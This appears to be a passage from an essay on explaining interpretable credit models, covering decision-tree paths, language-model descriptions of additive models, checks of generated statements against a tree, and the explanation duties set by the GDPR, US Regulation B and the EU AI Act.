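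An answer such as "Had you been older than 25" reveals a threshold in the decision tree, so a lender that wants to keep its tree secret would have the same worry as the lenders Zhong and colleagues consider.

### Putting a path into words

A template is the simplest way to produce text. *ExMo* (2022), a method that predicts with decision rules, uses a template that states the probability of the outcome, then lists each feature in the rule with the person's value and the limit. For a loan, the result might be "Probability of refusal is 0.9 because months in job (22) is below 24." The wording isn't elegant, but the applicant can see that she is two months short.

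ExpliClas, a web service that explains several types of decision tree, produces more natural sentences but leaves out the numbers. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Kids* (Alonso, 2019) uses it in a game that guesses basketball players' positions from their statistics. ExpliClas turns each branch of a tree into a rule and replaces each threshold with the nearest of the feature's three terms, such as small, medium and large. A child learns that someone is a point guard because he has medium height and a small number of rebounds. That is fine for a game, but an applicant who learns only that her employment was "short" can't tell whether she missed the limit by two months or twenty. ExpliClas partly makes up for this by examining alternative branches when a value is close to a threshold.

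The game also chooses explanations in a way that would be unacceptable in a lender. It takes a vote among three trees and a set of fuzzy rules, then gives the shortest explanation from the models on the winning side. If a child picks the same player again, it usually gives a different explanation to avoid sounding robotic. A loan applicant who asked twice would get two different reasons. Each reason might correctly describe one of the models, but not the vote that decided her case.

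Whether text helps depends on the reader. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) compared ways of explaining how an AI agent chooses its actions. People correctly predicted about 1.3 more of the agent's actions with a tree than with a modified form of text, and about 1.1 more than with basic text, but they preferred to use the text. People with little experience of computer science had prediction scores about 2.2 higher with the modified text than with the tree. Most loan applicants are probably more like this group. This is some of the best evidence that wording alone can improve understanding of a readable model, although predicting an agent's actions is a different task from understanding a loan refusal.

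### Addressing what the reader expected

A decision tree's path can be accurate and still leave someone wondering why an obvious fact didn't count. Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues built a program that looks for such surprises (*Explaining Decision-Tree Predictions by Addressing Potential Conflicts between Predictions and Plausible Expectations*, 2021). It calculates from the training data how often each feature value goes with each outcome. If a value points towards one outcome and the tree predicts another, the program mentions the conflict before giving the path.

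One decision tree, for example, allocates places at a childcare centre. Among children who already have good childcare, 54% go on the waiting list and 11% get priority. The tree gives priority to one such child, so the text explaining the decision first says that a reader might have expected the waiting list. It then says that children with good childcare are almost certain to get priority if their parents' employment is challenging and their health is average.

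Maruf and colleagues showed people this kind of text beside a basic version that only stated the path, and collected 83 valid responses across two datasets. On the childcare data, people chose the longer text 112 times and the basic one 45 times. They rated the longer text more understandable (3.61 against 3.02 out of 5), but also more misleading, contradictory or irrelevant (2.72 against 2.55). On data about telephone customers, the preference was smaller, 117 to 78, and only the ratings for completeness differed significantly. The longer text was most valuable when the prediction differed from the person's guess. It averaged 60 words against 29, so length may explain part of the preference. The study collected only opinions and didn't test whether the longer text helped anyone understand the trees better.

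A more serious problem is that the program reports that a feature "has no effect on the outcome in this situation" whenever the feature is not on the path. In the loan tree, suppose all eight kinds of applicant are equally common. Everyone with an insufficient income is refused, compared with 62.5% of applicants overall, so the refused applicant would expect her insufficient income to have counted against her. Because income isn't on her path, this meets the program's conditions for a surprise, and the program would tell her that her income had no effect, even though an insufficient income alone guarantees refusal.

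The statement is true in a narrow sense, since she would still be refused if only her income changed. But the same is true of her debt, which the program counts as having an effect. The difference comes entirely from the order of the tests. If the lender used the redrawn tree with income at the root, the program would count income as having an effect and debt as having none.

The 2023 program from Maruf and colleagues has a similar problem with a decision tree for heart disease. If a high-risk 57-year-old man who doesn't smoke asks about smoking, the program's answer is that smoking has no effect on his prediction given his age, sex and cholesterol. Its answer to another question is that if he smoked more than 28 cigarettes a day, he would stay at high risk even if his HDL cholesterol improved to the best level. Both answers are true of the tree, but a man who asked only about smoking would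 be misled about how it can affect his prediction.

In that study, 89 people gave valid responses. They had to choose at least three follow-up questions about each of three patients, with a different goal for each patient: to understand the prediction, change it or keep it. The most popular question for every goal was what would lead to the other prediction. People found the answers useful even when they only wanted to understand the prediction, which supports Miller's view that people want contrastive explanations.

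### Descriptions by language models

A language model can describe a readable model without a template for every question. Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the curves of generalized additive models as lists of numbers. They supplied one curve at a time, because a whole model for pneumonia was too long for GPT-4 to take in at once. They then asked questions with known answers:

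| Task | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Read a value from a curve | 3 of 75 | 64 of 75 |
| Recognise a curve that only rises or only falls | 2 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Find the largest jump | 9 of 31 | 27 of 31 |

GPT-4 also wrongly said that nine of 50 other curves only rose or only fell, though most of the nine nearly did. Both language models date from 2023 and current ones are far more capable, so the error rates are mainly of historical interest. However, a few lines of ordinary code can do all three tasks without errors, so it makes more sense to have code work out the facts and leave the wording to the language model.

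Bordt and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 was describing the curves or relying on what it had learned in training. They took a model of survival on the Titanic and swapped the values for men and women. GPT-4's description changed to match, and it called the result counterintuitive. Its description also matched the curves when the researchers inverted a model of a well-known flower dataset. They describe this evidence as "far from conclusive" and warn that nothing guarantees a language model's answer is true.

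A language model can also add claims that don't come from the model it is explaining. GPT-4 pointed out that the predicted risk of death from pneumonia fell at very high levels of creatinine, a substance in the blood that usually indicates worse health when it is high. It suggested that there might be too few such patients, or that they might get more aggressive treatment. A clinician rated the response accurate and potentially useful. The fall in predicted risk comes from the additive model, but the treatment explanation is a guess about hospitals, and GPT-4 worded it as one. The guess may be right, as it was for asthma, but someone has to check hospital records to find out.

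*Explaining Tree Model Decisions in Natural Language for Network Intrusion Detection* (2023) describes a method that encourages this kind of addition. It inserts the tree's decision path into a template and passes the result to a language model, which can also explain why the tree favours certain classes when a feature is beyond a threshold. In the loan tree, the 24-month limit was only the midpoint between two past borrowers' values. A language model asked to explain this limit will probably say something sensible about probation periods or stable earnings. The applicant would then receive a justification that had nothing to do with how the limit was set.

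### Parts that need labels

The models discussed so far have features with familiar names. Other models have a structure simple enough to trace, but somebody has to label their parts before people can understand them. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, from 2025, are small language models in which most of the weights are zero. Each internal unit therefore has few connections, and a researcher can follow the ones behind a simple behaviour. To understand what a unit does, she still has to look at when it is active and propose a label such as "detects an opening quotation mark".

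A concept bottleneck model first scores each case on a set of named concepts, then predicts the outcome from those scores alone. Some language models also have this design. Developers can train each score to match human judgments of the concept, which gives some evidence that the concept's name describes what the score measures but doesn't guarantee it.

A label is separate from the function that makes the prediction, even in the loan tree, where changing the words "employment short" would not change any decision. The lender defined that label to mean less than 24 months, so anyone can check it against the tree's test. A label for a unit in a neural network, however, is a hypothesis about what the unit does, and it needs evidence, as Merry and colleagues require of their annotations. Somebody has to produce such labels after training, and until then most people get no explanation from the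 sparse model. It therefore seems reasonable to call a program that produces them an explanation component, and to say that these models need one.

*SemTree* (2026) is an intermediate case. It builds decision trees in which each node is labeled with the written question that a model answers there. One tree checks online listings for claims that a product makes people taller. The first node tests whether a listing makes such a claim, and the second tests whether the claim concerns minors, which would exempt it. One listing made the claim but mentioned no child, teenager or age. The model still answered yes at the second node, with a probability of 0.51, so the tree missed the violation.

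A reader who trusted the label would conclude that the advertisement was about children. Even so, the path was useful because it showed a reviewer which answer to overrule. For a children's milk powder, the same exemption correctly removed a false alarm that came from judging the whole clause at once. A tree like this is easy to follow, but the reader has to check each answer against the listing.

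Some people would want an explanation to justify adding a model's parts together as well as label them. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) discusses a chart that breaks a mortality score of 4 into contributions from four named features (2.5 + 0.5 + 3 − 2). The survey calls this a black-box explanation if the user isn't told what the numbers mean in medicine or why it makes sense to add them.

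### Explanations that hide the real reason

An explanation that comes with a prediction can be misleading even if the model is designed to use it. Concept leakage is one way this happens. Suppose a network scores applicants on "job security", and a small decision tree uses the score. The network gives 0.20 to people with insecure jobs and insufficient incomes, and 0.22 to people with equally insecure jobs and sufficient incomes. If the tree splits at 0.21, it appears to test job security but actually separates these people by income. An applicant with an insufficient income would be told that her job was slightly too insecure.

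Training can produce this result without anyone intending it, because the extra information makes the predictions more accurate. A tester can detect it by changing an applicant's income, leaving everything about her job the same, and checking whether the job security score moves. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 before the tree uses it would remove the extra information in this example, but might make the predictions less accurate.

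Some self-explaining graph networks can fail more completely. In these designs, one network picks out a part of the graph and another makes the prediction from that part, which then serves as the explanation. Suppose the same design were used on loan applications, with the first network receiving the whole application and passing on just one fact. Because the two networks train together, they could learn a code in which the first sends the applicant's debt if she should be refused and her postcode if she should be approved. The second could then make the right prediction from which type of fact it received, regardless of the size of the debt or the particular postcode.

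Such a system could make every decision correctly while giving debt as the reason for every refusal, even for someone with no debt and too little income. A common test of faithfulness is to remove the highlighted part and see whether the prediction changes. This system could pass, because without the debt figure the second network doesn't get the signal to refuse. The explanation affects the output, but not in the way a reader would assume. The loan tree can't contain a hidden code like this, because its tests use the applicant's own facts and everyone can see what follows from each answer.

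### Checking a statement against the tree

Generated text can also misstate a simple tree. An explanation for the refused applicant might read, "We refused your application because of your high debt." High debt alone isn't enough for a refusal, because the tree approves people with high debt if they have long employment and a sufficient income. The explanation still sounds right because debt is the first test on her path.

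Defenders of interpretable models can fairly reply that a program can check every such sentence against the tree before the lender sends it. The check starts by turning the sentence into an exact claim. If the claim is that certain facts were enough for refusal, the program runs the deletion algorithm's sufficiency test. If a case with those facts can still reach an "approve" leaf, the claim is false and the path to that leaf is a counterexample. If the claim is about what would change the decision, the program makes the change and runs the new case through the tree.

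| Sentence in the letter | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Your debt is high and your employment is short." | These are the answers on her path | True |
| "We refused you because of your high debt." | High debt is enough for refusal | False: it is not enough with long employment and sufficient income |
| "We refused you because of your high debt and short employment." | Together they are enough | True, and neither is unnecessary |
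| "We would have approved you if your debt had been low." | Changing debt alone reverses the decision | False: her income is insufficient |

Software for the harder parts already exists. CRIL, a French computer science laboratory, documents a tool that turns a decision tree into a logical formula and uses a solver to find sufficient reasons, ruling out each one so that the next is different. A lender could check its letters against the tool's output or write them from that output. Additive models allow similar checks. A program that compared neighbouring values on each curve would have caught all nine of GPT-4's mistakes about curves that only rose or only fell.

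The weakest step is turning the sentence into a claim. "Because of your high debt" might mean that debt was enough, that it was one of several reasons, or only that the tree tested it. Maruf and colleagues' statement that income had "no effect" would pass a check that changed only income, but fail one that tested whether income was enough for refusal. A language model translating the sentence might interpret it in whichever way makes it true. Templates avoid this because the programmer fixes the meaning of each sentence in advance, but they cover only the questions that someone anticipated.

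A statement can pass the check and still be unhelpful. Zhong and colleagues' padded reasons, which include irrelevant conditions about age, would pass a test of sufficiency, though a further test for unnecessary conditions would catch them. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) point out that even rigorous explanations of decision trees, which a computer can find quickly, may be too long for people to take in. The check also can't test claims about hospitals or borrowers. In a model with labelled parts, it can confirm that "job security" was below 0.21 without detecting that the score measures income.

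Expecting the recipient to do any of this checking would be unrealistic. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes an online study in which many participants spent little time on the explanations and didn't always consider them in detail. An applicant reading a refusal letter has more at stake than those participants, but she may not have the tree, and without it neither she nor anyone acting for her can do the check.

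## What the law requires beyond an interpretable model

Loan applicants seldom see a lender's model unless a law requires the lender to reveal something about it. Under European data protection law and American credit law, a lender can't meet its duty to explain a refusal just by sending the applicant the model, even if the model is interpretable. An interpretable model is therefore not always its own explanation, although neither law requires separate explanation software.

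### A refused phone contract in Vienna

The leading European case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, which sells automated credit assessments, had rated her as insufficiently creditworthy. CK relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them by purely automated means.

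Dun & Bradstreet had told CK her score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian federal court held in October 2019 that this didn't let her understand how the company had arrived at the score. A sum with equal weights is about as simple as a model can be, but CK couldn't work out anything about her own case without knowing what value the company had assigned to each fact. The description may also have been untrue, because the score the company sent her suggested very good credit standing, whereas the assessment behind the refusal judged her unable to pay €10 a month.

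The company gave her nothing more, and the city council refused to enforce the ruling. CK went to court again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that the company should disclose:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

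The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account. Together, these items would disclose nearly the whole model, along with test cases. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR requires this much disclosure.

### What the court decided

Lawyers had argued for years about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, because the phrase appears only in a recital, which is part of the introductory text. The court settled this in February 2025, holding that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated procedure works and of its result in their case. It argued mainly from the right's purpose, since the GDPR lets people contest automated decisions and they can't do that without understanding the reasons for them.

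The explanation has to be concise, intelligible and easy to access. According to the court, neither "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company also can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse for not explaining it. It must describe the procedure and principles that it actually applied in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used.

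The court suggested that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a contrastive explanation, but "how far" calls for amounts as well as feature names.

The judgment doesn't give CK the right to check everything herself. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to a supervisory authority or court, which decides how much she may see. Under the same judgment, the GDPR precludes an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A lender therefore can't refuse to explain a model just because it is secret, but the applicant may have to rely on an official to confirm that the explanation is true.

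### Whether the loan tree would satisfy the court

The judgment rejects formulas and step-by-step descriptions because people can't readily understand them, but a plainly worded tree with three kinds of test may well be concise and intelligible. The judgment doesn't decide the point, since Dun & Bradstreet never offered CK such a tree. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), leaves out the word "complex" and says that merely communicating an algorithm isn't enough. Even the loan tree would fail on that wording, but the press release isn't binding.

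The refused applicant's path through the tree is a stronger candidate for the explanation the law requires than the whole tree is. "Debt high, employment short" lists exactly the data the program used in her case and describes the procedure the lender applied. Citing her other sufficient reason, insufficient income, would misstate which data the program used.

The path follows the court's suggestion about changes less well because it leaves out the income test and the 24-month limit. A letter could give her both in two sentences: "We would have approved your application if your income had been sufficient and you had been in your job for at least 24 months. We would also have approved it if your income had been sufficient and your debt had been low." The letter would also need to include figures for income and debt.

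The judgment supports the conclusion that disclosing a model doesn't automatically satisfy the duty to explain, because the duty is defined by what the recipient can understand and do. Disclosing a small enough model might still be enough. Under the NIST report's test, by contrast, a readable model counts as an explanation whether or not a particular applicant can follow it.

### Reasons for refusal in American credit law

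In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, entitle applicants who are refused credit to a statement of reasons. Section 1002.9(b)(2) of Regulation B requires the statement to be specific and to give the principal reasons for the refusal. It isn't enough for a lender to say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

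In its official commentary, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2014) applies the rules to every method of evaluating credit, whether the lender uses human judgement or a scoring system. A lender that uses a three-row scorecard must therefore identify the principal reasons, just as a lender with a neural network must, and the regulation does not provide for publishing the scorecard instead.

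Under the commentary, the reasons in the lender's letter must relate to factors that the system actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason. More than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. Because the reasons must reflect what the lender actually considered, the way the tree is drawn affects which reasons it can give. With the original loan tree, a lender would have difficulty justifying income as a reason for the refusal, whereas with the redrawn tree, income would be the only reason it could give.

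The American duty is limited in other respects. A lender needn't say how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. It must name a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if she can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The statement of reasons is therefore a kind of summary trace. These provisions don't give an applicant the right to know why short employment should count against her.

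### One scorecard with two principal reasons

A scorecard shows the points for each factor, but the points alone don't identify the principal reason, because a factor can only be low in comparison with something. The commentary describes two acceptable comparisons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar to those of either one.

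Suppose a lender adds up points for income, credit history and tenure, meaning time in the current job, and approves anyone with at least 90. An applicant scores 60. The figures are invented:

| | Income | History | Tenure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 20 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Average near the pass mark | 30 | 45 | 15 | 90 |
| Her shortfall against that average | 10 | **15** | 5 | 30 |
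| Average of all applicants | 45 | 40 | 20 | 105 |
| Her shortfall against that average | **25** | 10 | 10 | 45 |

The first method compares her with people who only just passed. They tended to have modest incomes and good credit histories, so her income looks fairly ordinary beside theirs and her principal reason is credit history. Her principal reason becomes income under the second method, which compares her with applicants as a whole, who earned much more. Both answers are faithful to the scorecard, and the lender may use either method.

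Studying the scorecard would not settle the matter, because the averages come from the lender's records of other applicants. Someone has to choose the comparison group and supply the figures, and a lender could choose the group that suits it.

The second method gives the same numbers as interventional SHAP, except for their signs. SHAP adds only a comparison with the average to a scorecard like this one, but that comparison matters to a lender that has to name a principal reason.

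Neither method reliably tells the applicant what to do next. Suppose the most anyone can score is 60 for income, 50 for history and 30 for tenure. A perfect history would bring this applicant to only 80 points, so she would still be refused even if she fixed the "principal reason" given by the first method. A high enough income would get her the loan by itself, as would large improvements in history and tenure together. An extraction program could find both routes from the points and the pass mark alone, without any averages. The questions "What was the main reason?" and "What would have changed it?" therefore have different answers and need different information.

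Both methods appear in the 2014 edition of the commentary. The Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2003), a parallel version of the regulation, was still in the federal code in July 2026. An amendment removing one method would make lenders' letters more uniform, but lenders would still have to get the comparison from outside the scorecard.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a separate law from the GDPR, divides the work of explaining between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that include, where applicable, information that helps to explain the output. In lending, this information is meant for the lender's staff, so a clear decision tree with good documentation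 would do much to meet the article, whether or not the applicant understood it.

Under Article 86, as given on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, an applicant can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision it based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer has to explain the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it.

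The second of these can't be found in any model. If a loan officer consulted the tree and then decided for himself, the applicant would need to know whether he could overrule it and what else he considered. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Since the GDPR covers purely automated decisions, the article will probably be used mainly when a human makes the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, argues that the explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively.

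The two articles apply from different dates. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act and postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards weren't ready. The delay affects uses such as credit assessment (National Law Review, 2026), for which Article 13 now applies from 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, it applies from 2 August 2028.

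Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendment didn't postpone. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, so the right to an explanation already formally exists. It is doubtful that anyone can use it yet, because it concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027.

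A transitional rule also covers systems already in use when the postponed rules take effect. The Act will apply to their operators only if the systems' design later changes significantly, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. Read literally, this rule also covers Article 86, so a private lender that introduced its loan tree in 2026 and did not change it might never owe anyone an explanation under the AI Act. Retraining that moved the employment limit from 24 months to 21 might or might not count as a significant change. The lender would still have its duties under the GDPR.

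### A technical specification

Standards bodies have also addressed explainability, though their documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. ISO/IEC TS 6254, a 2025 technical specification, describes methods for meeting the explainability objectives of different stakeholders, such as developers, policymakers and end users, over the life of an AI system. The loan tree, though readable, might meet the developer's need to debug it but not the applicant's need to know what to change.

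The related vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, defines explainability as an AI system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way people understand. A note adds that this answers the question "why?" without arguing that the result was the best one, so the definition, like the American rules, leaves out justification. But the word "express" seems to require the system itself to state the factors, and a loan decision tree that returns only "refuse" would have trouble doing that. The laws require less of the system because they place that duty on someone else.

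### Who has to do the explaining

The GDPR places the duty to explain on the controller, the organisation responsible for the data. American law places it on the creditor, and Article 86 of the EU AI Act places it on the deployer. None of these provisions requires the model, or any program attached to it, to produce the explanation. Regulation B lets some lenders give their reasons orally, as long as the applicant can ask for written confirmation. Its sample refusal form is a list of boxes to tick, including "length of employment" and insufficient income.

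A clerk could therefore meet the American duty for the loan tree by hand. For the scorecard, someone would have to calculate and record the averages occasionally, and each refusal would then take three subtractions. To meet the European duty, the lender could prepare a short letter for each kind of refused applicant and fill in the relevant figures. A lender with thousands of refusals a week would want a program to do all this to save money, though the law wouldn't require one.

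Because the decision tree is readable, the clerk can see which tests the applicant failed and what would have happened on the other branches, so she can write an accurate letter. If the lender replaced the tree with a neural network, its legal duty would stay the same, but the clerk would need software to find the reasons. A lender that uses an interpretable model may therefore not need a separate explanation component, but it must still explain its decisions.
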